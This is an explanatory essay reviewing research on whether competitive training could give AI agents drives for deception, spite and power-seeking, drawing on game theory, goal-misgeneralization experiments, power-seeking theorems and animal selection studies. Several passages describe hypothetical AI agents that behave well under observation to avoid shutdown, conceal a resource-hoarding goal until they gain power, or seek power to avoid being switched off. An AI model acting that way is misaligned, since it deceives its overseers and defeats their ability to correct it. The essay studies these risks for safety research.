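# Whether competitive training gives AI agents drives for deception, aggression and power

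## What competitive training is and why it worries people

Competitive training is a way of building AI agents by making each agent's reward, or its survival into the next round of training, depend on how it performs against other agents. Since the 1990s researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon, Go and several video games at or above the level of the best humans. Around 2019 some of them began to argue that it might also lead to general AI, meaning a system with roughly the whole range of human abilities. This worried people who work on AI safety, because humans also developed among rivals, and if competition made them prone to lie, fight and scheme for power, it might do the same to AI agents.

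The value of the comparison depends on whether competition produces the behaviour in artificial agents at all, and on whether agents then show it only in contests where it helps them or in every setting.

### Learning against an opponent

Most competitive training uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The designer chooses the reward but does not write the policy, which modern systems store in a neural network.

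When several agents learn at once, each agent's reward can depend on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. For example, two crews fishing the same lake each want the bigger catch, but both lose if the fish run out. A common method for zero-sum games is self-play, where an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always faces an opponent of about its own strength.

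*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) showed what competitive training can do, using a game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. After a preparation period in which the seekers could not move, the hiders scored +1 at each time step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the reverse. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, so no part of it concerned boxes or ramps.

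At first the agents just ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them in place as shelters. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move. The researchers thought the agents would find no more strategies. But by 380 million games, the seekers had found that they could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the floor, which the simulated physics allowed. The hiders then began locking every box as well.

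Nobody had planned that series of problems. Each team's solution became the other team's next problem. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) had coined the word autocurriculum for this pattern, in which agents create a sequence of ever harder challenges for one another as they adapt. In practice, the challenges do not reliably get harder. In a game built like rock-paper-scissors, agents can cycle through the same counter-moves indefinitely, and an agent that forgets how to beat an old opponent may have to learn it again. Designers of self-play therefore tend to keep a large and varied stock of past versions for agents to train against.

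### Why it looked like a road to general AI

Leibo and his co-authors, who worked at DeepMind, were trying to get round what they called the "problem problem", which is that an agent becomes only as clever as its environment requires, and people have to build environments by hand. They gave the example of someone placing black stones alone on a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The player soon learns to line the edge of the board and then has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. They argued that life on Earth solved a similar problem in the same way, since each species' innovations change the world to which other species must adapt.

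This is more than a biological analogy, because self-play helped programs such as AlphaGo reach superhuman strength at Go. Baker and colleagues hoped that autocurricula in rich physical worlds could eventually produce an unbounded number of skills that matter to humans. But when they moved their hide-and-seek agents to new tests of memory, navigation and construction, the agents beat untrained ones on several tests by small margins.

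Jeff Clune, then at Uber and the University of Wyoming, also took inspiration from evolution but doubted self-play as a method. In *AI-GAs* (2019) he pointed out that self-play in virtual soccer or Go, however long it runs, will never produce an agent that writes poetry or does science, because the environment stays fixed. He wanted algorithms that also keep generating new environments. This broader programme, open-ended search, outlasted the excitement over self-play. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) still argues that superhuman AI requires it.

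### What might come along with the skills

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, an essay from January 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo observed that humans have skills and motivations, such as deception, manipulation and a hunger for power, that would be dangerous in a general AI. He thought it plausible that many of these traits developed because humans competed with each other. Agents trained through competition might acquire them too, while an AI trained only to answer questions, or to do some other limited task, would probably be safer. Ngo based this conjecture on human history, not experiments, and warned readers that he did not believe all eight claims as stated.

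Designers may find it hard to choose a reward that discourages such traits, as Ngo explained in an earlier essay, *Multi-agent safety* (2020). Suppose they reward a population of agents for gathering virtual food. To get more of it, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate and form coalitions. The designers want those skills and hardly care about the food. But if most of what the agents learn comes from dealing with one another, the reward gives the designers little control over the motives that develop. It is also unclear which behaviour they should penalise, since competing for simulated food involves few tasks like those people want done in the real world.

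*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes explicit incentives, which are what the search process rewards, from agent incentives, which are what the resulting agent pursues. In human evolution, the explicit incentive was survival and reproduction. One of the resulting agent incentives is hunger, which served people well when food was scarce but now contributes to deaths from obesity in rich countries. In the same example, humans also care about justice and art, and use birth control, because their motives drifted away from what evolution rewarded. A gap between reward and motive is therefore a loss of control, but the result won't necessarily be bad.

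*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, states the worry more carefully. It describes selection pressures, which are anything in training or deployment that makes some traits spread or strengthen and others fade. Training is one such pressure. Developers and users exert another when they copy some models and drop others, and the researcher Dan Hendrycks has built an argument about AI and natural selection on this point. The report divides the traits that selection can favour into capabilities, such as being able to plant a false belief in someone's mind, and dispositions, such as a tendency to do so. An agent may develop the tendency only once it has the ability. Hide-and-seek showed competition building capabilities very quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about dispositions, which are what Ngo's conjecture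 mostly concerns.

Hammond and colleagues also think it plausible that evolution gave humans traits such as vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders, and that training could select for the same traits in AI agents where their goals directly conflict, as when they compete for a limited resource, or where selection is relative. Relative selection rewards or keeps agents for doing better than others, while absolute selection depends only on an agent's own score. Under relative selection, an agent can succeed by making a rival do worse, which could favour spite, an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want. The paper lists questions that "remain largely unanswered", including whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict, and whether any such effect lasts through later training or shows up in unrelated tasks.

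They also name human data as a source of bad dispositions. A language model that schemes against a rival may have learned to scheme from human writing, without any competitive training. So if a language model behaves badly in a contest, that is not by itself evidence that competitive training caused the behaviour.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the worry is a chain of four claims.

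1. Developers train advanced AI competitively.
2. Competition rewards deception, aggression or power-seeking.
3. Training leaves the behaviour in the agent as a drive, and not only as a strategy.
4. The drive survives further training and reaches deployment.

Deception here means behaviour that benefits an agent by giving another agent false beliefs, whether or not the first agent can be said to intend it. Power-seeking means acting to gain resources, options or control that would help with many different goals. The argument that competitive training produces these drives has several steps, all of which must hold, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Mathematics can show when competition rewards such behaviour. Simple experiments can too, such as one in which learning agents gather apples and can knock each other out of play, but neither can show how companies train their products.

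Ngo argued in *Multi-agent safety* that a drive would probably survive further training. In Ngo's example, an agent acquires a core motivation to amass resources because resources helped in almost every situation it met during a long competitive upbringing. Developers then fine-tune it (give it a short second round of training) to run a company without hoarding resources for itself. The agent could lose the old motivation, or it could keep it and work out that the surest way to get resources is to behave well until it has more power. In either case, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that training had repeatedly reinforced.

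Ngo's proposed remedy was to train agents to obey human instructions during the long competitive phase. One commenter replied that the remedy fails by the same reasoning, because an agent that already cares about resources can learn that obedience brings resources. Ngo conceded the risk but thought timing would help, because obedience training could start perhaps 20% of the way through instead of 99%. Both sides are reasoning about what agents would easily learn in training, and neither has measurements. The argument also assumes that the agent has a lasting goal to conceal. If the agent hoards only in response to rivals and stops when they are gone, it has no hidden goal that fine-tuning could fail to remove.

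### Telling a drive from a strategy

Here, a strategy is behaviour that an agent uses only when it helps earn reward, while a drive is a tendency that persists even when the behaviour no longer helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated world in which the two can be distinguished. An agent gets +1 for each apple it collects and −1 whenever a monster runs into it. It can also collect shields, which earn no reward themselves, but when a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once the monsters are gone.

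The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. By the later stages it had often destroyed every monster, but it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples as a result. Its behaviour fell somewhere between collecting shields whether or not they were useful and collecting them only when they were. Another agent, trained on games of 100 steps, had experienced stretches without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

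In the short games, a policy that always favours shields and a policy that favours them only near monsters earn about the same reward, so an observer can't tell from a good training score which one the agent has. To find out, the observer needs a situation where the behaviour no longer earns reward but the agent still has the skill to do what does. Without that skill, the agent's failure may only show incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a game level "distinguishing" if it separates a true goal from a stand-in for it. Its example is a maze where a mouse earns reward for each chest it opens and needs a key to open one. A mouse that values keys for their own sake looks nearly normal when there are three keys and ten chests, but when there are ten keys and three chests, it makes long detours for keys it cannot use.

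An earlier experiment found just that. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Ngo's fictional executive hoards for much the same reason, having learned to value a means as an end.

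These results make it hard to dismiss the idea that useful behaviour can become a drive. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, since Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. Nor did any of these agents face a rival that was learning too, as the monsters were just part of the environment. Small changes to training also sometimes helped a lot. In another game that Langosco and colleagues studied, the agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when they moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Drives of this kind seem to be a result of narrow training, whether or not that training is competitive.

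Behaviour that persists after it is no longer rewarded reveals a drive, but if the behaviour stops, that is weaker evidence that there is no drive, at least in a capable agent. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues an unwanted goal but behaves perfectly throughout training because it knows its developers might otherwise shut it down. A shield-collecting agent could not do that, but for more capable systems, good behaviour under observation is somewhat weaker evidence that they have no unwanted goals.

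### Honesty arose among rivals too

A commenter on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* raised an early objection to Ngo's comparison, noting that honesty also arose in humans through living among other humans. If evolution among rivals produced both deception and honesty, competition alone does not predict which of them training will produce in AI agents. The commenter leaned towards optimism.

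Another commenter answered that honesty evolved under particular conditions, in groups that could make promises binding or make lying hurt the liar. An AI that learns alone, facing humans who do not adapt to it, has no such group, so deception should win. Kinship was another condition. The commenter quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's calculation for a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of death. If the child is a sibling, with an even chance of carrying the gene, five copies survive for each one lost. For a nephew the ratio is two and a half to one, and for a first cousin the benefit is slight. AI training won't necessarily include anything like kinship. The first commenter then raised a more worrying possibility, that AIs might evolve honesty towards one another but not towards people.

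Leibo and colleagues had already described one way group life can reduce aggression. They suggest that people in small human societies banded together to punish violent members, often by killing them, and that over many generations this reduced the number of aggressive individuals. People became more tolerant and communicated better, and the better communication made it easier to organise against the next offender.

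The objection narrows Ngo's conjecture but doesn't refute it. Human evolution was a mixed-motive game, with allies, relatives and reputations as well as enemies, and it produced virtues along with vices. The famous successes of self-play, however, came from zero-sum games. When two players' interests are strictly opposed, neither gains by being honest, because any true information that helps the listener hurts the speaker. Training on such games would therefore lack the conditions that made honesty advantageous among humans, but mixed-motive games might reward either honesty or deceit, depending on who meets whom, how often, and what a cheat stands to lose.

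## Mathematical models of when harming rivals and gaining power pays

Whether deception or aggression benefits an individual depends partly on what it stands to lose, a question biologists have studied with mathematical models. Animals of the same species compete for mates and territory, but in most species the males don't fight to the death. In many snake species the males wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers together but don't attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. Biologists usually explained this restraint as protecting the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) showed that it can also benefit the individual.

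### Hawks and doves

The simplest version of the argument is the hawk-dove game, as *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) presents it. Two animals compete for a resource that gives the winner V extra offspring. A hawk escalates until it wins or is injured, and an injury means C fewer offspring. A dove makes threatening displays but retreats if the other animal escalates. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of gaining V without a fight.

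| Payoff to the animal on the left | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose a share p of the population are hawks and animals meet at random. A hawk then averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a dove averages (1 − p)V/2, so the hawk's advantage is (V − pC)/2. Whichever type does better on average leaves more offspring. If V is less than C, the mix stops changing when the advantage reaches zero, at p = V/C. If the value of winning, V, is greater than the harm from an injury, C, hawks take over completely.

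Maynard Smith and Price valued a win at 60 and a serious injury at −100. With those numbers, hawks settle at 60% of the population. If only 30% are hawks, a hawk averages 36 and a dove 21, so hawks spread. At 90%, a hawk averages −12 and a dove 3, so hawks decline. At 60%, both average 12. Selection therefore limits aggression, but the animals would do better in a population of only doves, where each would average 30.

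The formula applies whether or not aggression is a fixed trait. The population is stable if 60% of animals always escalate, or if every animal escalates in 60% of its contests. Animals capable of violence also don't have to fight. If contestants can tell which of them arrived first, the rule "escalate if you were first, otherwise retreat" is stable too, and it averages 30 per contest because nobody gets hurt. A lone hawk in such a population would average 20, because it would win without a fight whenever it arrived first but have to fight whenever it arrived second.

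The 1973 paper used a richer computer model with five ways of fighting. Besides hawks and a dove-like "mouse", it included a "retaliator", which fights conventionally unless attacked and then hits back. Over 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing, hawks averaged −19.5 against other hawks, while mice averaged 19.5 against hawks, so mice could invade a population of hawks. No other type could invade a population of retaliators, because none did better there than the retaliators themselves. Maynard Smith and Parker report that a later analysis by Gale and Eaves found a second stable outcome in the same model, a mixture of hawks and bullies, which attack but back down when the opponent fights back. Which outcome evolves depends on how the ancestors behaved, so even a full description of the competition is not enough to predict how the competitors will end up behaving.

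Restraint also depends on being able to lose and try again. When Maynard Smith and Price made the penalty for retreating equal to the penalty for serious injury, as if each animal had only one fight in its life, all-out fighting became the best strategy. Competitive training that discards every loser is closer to that case than to the usual one, in which a loser can fight again.

### When success is relative

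The hawk-dove formula assumes a population so large that one animal's injury does not noticeably affect the others' prospects. In a small group, or in training that ranks agents against each other, a rival's loss can be a benefit even when it brings no other gain.

Let an act cost the agent 1 point and cost one rival 3 points. An agent judged on its own score loses a point and has no reason to do it. Now judge the agent by its lead over the average rival in a group of n agents. There are n − 1 rivals, so the act lowers their average by 3/(n − 1), and the agent's lead changes by

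−1 + 3/(n − 1).

The gain is +2 with two agents, 0 with four and −0.7 with eleven. In general, an agent gains from harming one rival when the damage, divided by what the agent gives up to inflict it, is greater than the number of rivals. Many harmful acts are therefore worthwhile against a single rival but not when there are several.

The same effect makes it hard for small populations of hawks to become less aggressive. In a group of four hawks that all fight one another, each averages −20 per contest. If one turns dove, its average rises to 0, because it always retreats unhurt. But each remaining hawk now wins against it without a fight, which raises the hawks' average to about 7. The dove does better than before but now has the lowest average in the group. In a population of N animals, the stable rate of escalation is V/C multiplied by N/(N − 2), up to a maximum of 1. With the values used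 above, animals escalate in every contest in a population of five, in 75% of contests in a population of ten, and in about 61% in a population of a hundred.

Schaffer's *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988) showed that in a finite population, a stable player acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own, and does so more strongly the smaller the population is. Neill's *Evolutionary stability for large populations* (2004) reports that, for the hawk-dove game, Schaffer found that the difference from Maynard Smith's result disappears as the population grows. Konrad and Morath's *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2013) applied the idea to small sets of players, such as the countries of one region. It found that players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions of resources that players would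 accept at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton had reached a similar conclusion in 1970 through his work on kinship. Under his rule, selection favours an act when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the recipient's genetic relatedness to the actor, exceeds the actor's own loss. Harm is a negative benefit, so it can satisfy the rule only if relatedness is also negative. Relatedness can be negative because it is measured relative to an average. If that average covers the whole population, including the actor, who is perfectly similar to itself, everyone else falls slightly below it, with a relatedness of −1/(N − 1). For an actor that loses 1 to inflict a harm of 3, Hamilton's rule again gives −1 + 3/(N − 1).

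Researchers disagree about whether to call this spite. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue that an animal which harms others at random benefits because it or its offspring then face less competition. They therefore class the harm as selfish, and argue that true spite evolves only when animals can direct harm at those less related to them than the bystanders who benefit. They give the example of male fig wasps, which fight over the females inside a fig and fight much harder when there are few males. The distinction also applies to artificial agents. If an agent harms others to improve its ranking, the harm should stop when the ranking stops mattering, which makes it a strategy in the sense used here.

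Rankings can create an incentive to harm rivals even among programs that people write by hand. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. Occasionally a player can remove 100 points from its opponent's score, undetected and without changing its own. If prize money is proportional to points, the player has no reason to do this. If prizes depend on rank, it should always do it, even if doing so lost it a few points. Oesterheld expects the problem to shrink as more people enter, as the calculation above suggests, unless only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other. Their encounters are then practically zero-sum, however many others take part.

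His remedy is to split the entrants into two groups, have each program play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. No program can then hurt the ones it is ranked against. The drawback is that each program meets fewer opponents, at most 20 instead of 39 when there are 40 entrants. Some methods of training language models have a similar separation. They grade several answers to the same question against each other, but no answer can damage the others, so the relative scoring does not reward harming rivals.

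### From harmful acts to a motive to harm

An agent that wants its rivals to suffer, whatever the effect on its own score, has something more than a good tournament plan. In 2023 Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, described four ways in which machine learning might produce spite in this sense:

- as a commitment device, when known spitefulness makes other agents give way;
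- as a direct proxy for reward, when an agent scores well by harming others and comes to value the harm;
- by inference from human behaviour, when an agent learns from people who retaliate even at a loss;
- through failed generalisation, when an agent extends a useful habit to cases where it no longer makes sense.

Only the first two depend on competition. Relative scoring leads to spite as a direct proxy for winning, because in a two-player contest "make the rival do worse" describes winning almost as well as "do better than the rival" does.

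Maynard Smith and Price had already noticed how a commitment device might work in animals. The best reply to a hawk is to retreat at once, so an animal gains if others believe it will fight recklessly. Many animals could fake recklessness, which gives rivals a reason to test them. But a bull elephant in musth, an aggressive condition, secretes a dark fluid that runs down its face. This signal can't be faked, and other elephants avoid a bull that shows it.

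Economists study the same logic with models in which selection acts on players' preferences, and players choose their actions rationally given those preferences. Consider two firms that sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 30 minus the total number of units sold. Each firm's profit is its sales multiplied by the price, so each unit one firm sells lowers the other's profit. Suppose each firm maximizes its own profit plus α times its rival's profit, while its evolutionary success still depends only on its own profit. A firm is altruistic if α is positive, selfish if α is zero, and spiteful if α is negative.

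The two firms are a case of a model that the economist Alex Possajennikov studied in 2000. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton write a player's payoff as a(κb + m − a), where a is its own action, b is the other player's, m is a constant and κ measures how much each player's action helps or hurts the other. Possajennikov showed that if players know each other's preferences and play accordingly, the only stable value of α, the weight a player puts on the other's payoff, is κ/(2 − κ). When actions help the other player, κ is positive and selection favours altruism. For the two firms, κ is −1 and the stable α is −1/3, so a firm would give up 1 unit of profit to cost its rival more than 3 units.

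Working through the firms' best choices shows where the advantage comes from.

| Situation | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 100 | 100 |
| Firm spiteful, rival selfish and aware of it | 108 | 81 |
| Both spiteful and aware of it | 84 | 84 |
| Firm spiteful, rival selfish and unaware of it | 97 | 83 |

Two selfish firms sell 10 units each. If one becomes spiteful and the other knows it, the selfish firm expects its rival to sell more and cuts its own sales to 9. The spiteful firm sells 12 and earns more than before, so spite spreads. Once both firms are spiteful, they each earn less than when both were selfish, but neither gains by giving up spite alone, because it would then earn 81 instead of the 84 it earns by staying spiteful.

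All of this depends on the rival observing the preference. A rival that doesn't know about the spite goes on selling 10 units, and the spiteful firm earns a profit of 97 instead of 100. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that only selfish preferences are stable when players lack this information. The literature reviewed in Alger and Weibull's *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018) suggests that evolution favours material self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is also large and well mixed.

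The last line of the table shows why the second condition matters. The spiteful firm's earnings have fallen from 100 to 97, but its rival's have fallen to 83. If selection kept whichever of the two firms earned more, the spiteful firm would survive even though its spite was hidden. So hiding agents' preferences from each other would weaken spite as a commitment device but would not weaken selection based on relative earnings.

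Another defence against a committed opponent is to ignore it. DiGiovanni and his co-authors added players that stick to one action whatever the other player wants, such as a firm that always sells 10 units. They proved that no type of player is then fully secure in symmetric two-player games where preferences are known and best replies are unique. Selfish, spiteful and altruistic players can all persist, but types that do equally well can replace any of them. If working out a best reply lowers a player's payoff even slightly, the only stable player is the one that always takes the ordinary selfish action.

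That proof concerns a single game. When players face many different games, storing one general preference may take fewer parameters than storing a separate fixed action for each game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players in environments with two games, and penalized players for every stored parameter. With a high enough penalty, the population converged on players that applied a single preference in both games. When harmful and helpful interactions were equally strong and equally common, that preference was mildly altruistic. When one game had strong negative effects and the other only weak positive ones, the preference was spiteful even if the harmful game made up as little as a tenth of play, and making that game more common hardly changed the result.

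This is the closest these models come to explaining how a strategy becomes a drive. An agent with a single preference for every game will apply it even where it gains nothing, because the penalty for having separate rules is larger than the payoff lost to mistakes. But the researchers set that penalty at about the size needed to produce this result. It was 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out best replies, which they concede may look unrealistic. The simulations contained no neural networks, so they can't show whether neural networks have a comparable bias towards general motives.

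### Spite that nobody selected for

Failed generalisation does not require such a bargain. Agents might learn to cooperate because each would punish any defector severely and permanently. If the threat works, no agent defects during training, so none carries out the punishment. Macé and colleagues point out that training then never corrects the punishment's severity, and that the first accidental defection after deployment could trigger it. They compare this to human revenge, which probably evolved to deter attacks. In economic games, people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again, when it can no longer serve as a deterrent.

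Macé and colleagues base their proposed remedies on the four routes. Developers could select agents on absolute performance, replace zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filter out human examples of pointless retaliation. But a useful agent must sometimes punish others to avoid being exploited, and an observer can't easily tell whether it is punishing to deter or out of spite. Macé and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI with human-friendly goals might get worse deals if rivals saw it as less spiteful, though they expect the effect to be small. They are unsure whether motives formed early in training would shape an agent's final goals at all. The four routes are hypotheses about learning that have some support from theorems about evolution, but no experiment in the essay tests them.

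### Machines that make more machines

Selection can also misdirect resources even when no agent harms a rival or has any motive. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy where machines produce both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine needs electricity, which is in fixed supply, and runs software that divides the machine's output. The software assigns the first h units to new hardware and the rest to consumers. New machines inherit the software, occasionally with small errors. Firms maximise profit and take market prices as given.

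In the efficient version of this economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement and leaves the rest of its output for people. An error that raises h slightly produces a machine that leaves more descendants and fewer goods. If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines with a high h sell at a lower price, firms use them less, and they die out. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is stable in this case.

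They prove that the opposite happens if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect. Prices then depend on a noisy signal of each machine's output, and a machine with a very small error looks almost exactly like an efficient one. A smaller error gives a proportionally smaller reproductive advantage, but the market penalty shrinks much faster. Roughly, an error one tenth as large has a tenth of the advantage and a hundredth of the penalty. Small enough errors therefore always spread. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce only machines and humans consume nothing.

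The conclusion is far more extreme than anything in the hawk-dove game, and it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Machines in the model copy their software directly into their successors, and only prices restrain them. In practice, a software company can keep a master copy and reinstall it, and a regulator can order tests or a recall. Ely and Szentes describe their model of replication as stylised. The comparison between the two rates remains useful despite these objections, because it shows why good but imperfect monitoring may fail against a long series of small changes even when it would catch a large one.

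### Measuring power

Machines that divert output to their own reproduction gain control of resources without seeking it. The usual argument that AI agents would seek power starts instead from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. For example, money helps with most plans, and almost every plan fails if someone switches the agent off first. This argument does not depend on agents reproducing or having rivals.

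Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They use Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a fixed list of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. Every state has a reward, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with present ones. An optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

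*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains the measure in two stages. As a first pass, the power of a state is the value of the best policy starting from there, for one known reward function. But power should mean being able to achieve a range of goals, so the full definition averages over many reward functions R:

power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)].

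Here V(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R collects from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent must stay forever. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can pick one to stay in forever. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the single room is worth 0.5 on average, but the best of the three is worth 0.75. The agent's power is therefore 0.5 in the single room and 0.75 in the hall.

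Now suppose the agent is patient enough that only its final room matters. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to the rooms, each room gets the highest reward equally often. Three of the four rooms are on the right, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the assignments, and therefore for most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves theorems that extend this kind of counting to a large class of decision processes. If the left-hand room represents being switched off, then staying on is optimal for most goals.

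"Most goals" here means most possible reward functions, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. If the reward favours the left-hand room, an optimal agent goes there, even though it gives up all its other options. The theorem shows that a randomly chosen goal would probably make power useful, so a designer has to choose the goal with care. It gives no estimate of how likely a company is to choose badly.

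*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its result covers many kinds of decision-maker whose choices can be turned towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of each outcome. It doesn't apply to an agent that always takes the left door, whatever the rewards, because that agent isn't retargetable. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained agents will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The theorem doesn't establish how far they do, which depends on the learning process.

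### Power among several agents

Power is useful in the corridor even though only one agent is there, so an AI might seek power without ever having competed. Other agents change how much power is available.

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended the measure to games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). They defined a player's power as the best payoff it could get given how the others are actually playing, averaged over the goals it might have. In games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' powers add up to at least that total, with equality if and only if everyone is at a Nash equilibrium.

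Each player's best available payoff is at least as high as its current one, so the best available payoffs add up to at least the fixed total. They equal it only if no player could do better by changing strategy, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. In a coin-matching game, where one player wins a point if the coins match and the other wins it if they differ, a player that always shows heads gives its opponent the power to win every round. If both players show heads and tails unpredictably, neither can exploit the other. Several agents can therefore have a lot of power at once when they play poorly. As they all improve, the sum of their best available payoffs falls to the fixed total, and one agent's power can then increase only if another's decreases.

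In *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo placed two agents with unrelated goals on a small grid, one representing a human and the other an AI. Each agent's rewards depended on where both agents stood, but were drawn independently of the other's rewards. They held the human's policy fixed while they worked out the AI's best policy, to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. They then calculated each agent's power at every combination of positions. Combinations that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less, although neither agent's goal referred to the other's.

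If this holds more widely, agents can come into conflict even when their goals are unrelated, and people could lose control to an AI that isn't spiteful. But the evidence comes from tiny environments with calculated policies, where agents can't negotiate, trade or form a reputation. Negotiation, trade and reputation made restraint and honesty beneficial among animals and people.

### What pays and what training leaves behind

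All these models identify behaviour that would succeed, but a learning algorithm has to find it first. Evolutionary models assume that every relevant mutant eventually appears, whereas an agent can't learn the results of an action it never tries in training. An algorithm may also stop improving once its policy is good enough. In hide-and-seek, the seekers could have ridden boxes from the start, but they discovered this only late in training.

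A more basic limitation is that the power theorems don't show that agents will develop a lasting drive for power. An optimal policy seeks power only where power helps, so unlike the agent in the maze experiment, it would never hoard useless keys. A drive persists after it stops being useful, so a perfectly optimal agent would not have one unless its reward function happened to reward power itself. The theorems therefore support the claim that competition or scarcity can make power-seeking a good strategy, but the claim that training turns it into a drive depends on the ways that real learning falls short of the optimum.

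## Selection experiments on animals and evolved robots

The mathematical models calculate which behaviours succeed from a list of possible ones, whereas in a breeding experiment the researcher chooses which members of a population reproduce. By changing the basis for that choice, researchers can test whether one form of competition makes the descendants more aggressive or less honest than another. Nobody can rerun human evolution this way, but scientists have run such experiments on hens, quail, foxes and simulated robots.

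### Hens selected by the cage

Hens that share a cage often peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers usually respond by trimming their beaks. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports the results of a selection experiment, begun in 1982, that aimed to breed hens able to live together. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and judged each family by the performance of its whole cage. If a cage did badly, he rejected the entire family, including its best layer.

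In the second generation, 68% of the hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and yearly output rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen housed. Most of the extra eggs came from the hens living longer, though their laying rate also rose, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred days. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which was faster than Muir had expected.

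The unselected hens in this comparison lived alone, so the falling death rate could partly reflect better conditions in later years. A comparison in the seventh generation helps to rule this out. In a companion paper with the same title, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) kept three strains with intact beaks in the same kind of 12-hen cage. The selected hens fought and threatened each other less than hens from their unselected parent strain, and hens from a commercial strain did so most.

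In contests between two birds, however, selected hens were no less aggressive than unselected hens, and selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to dominate them. The selection had used only cages of hens, so it had never directly tested how males behaved. It seems to have produced birds that got on in a shared cage rather than birds that were peaceful in general.

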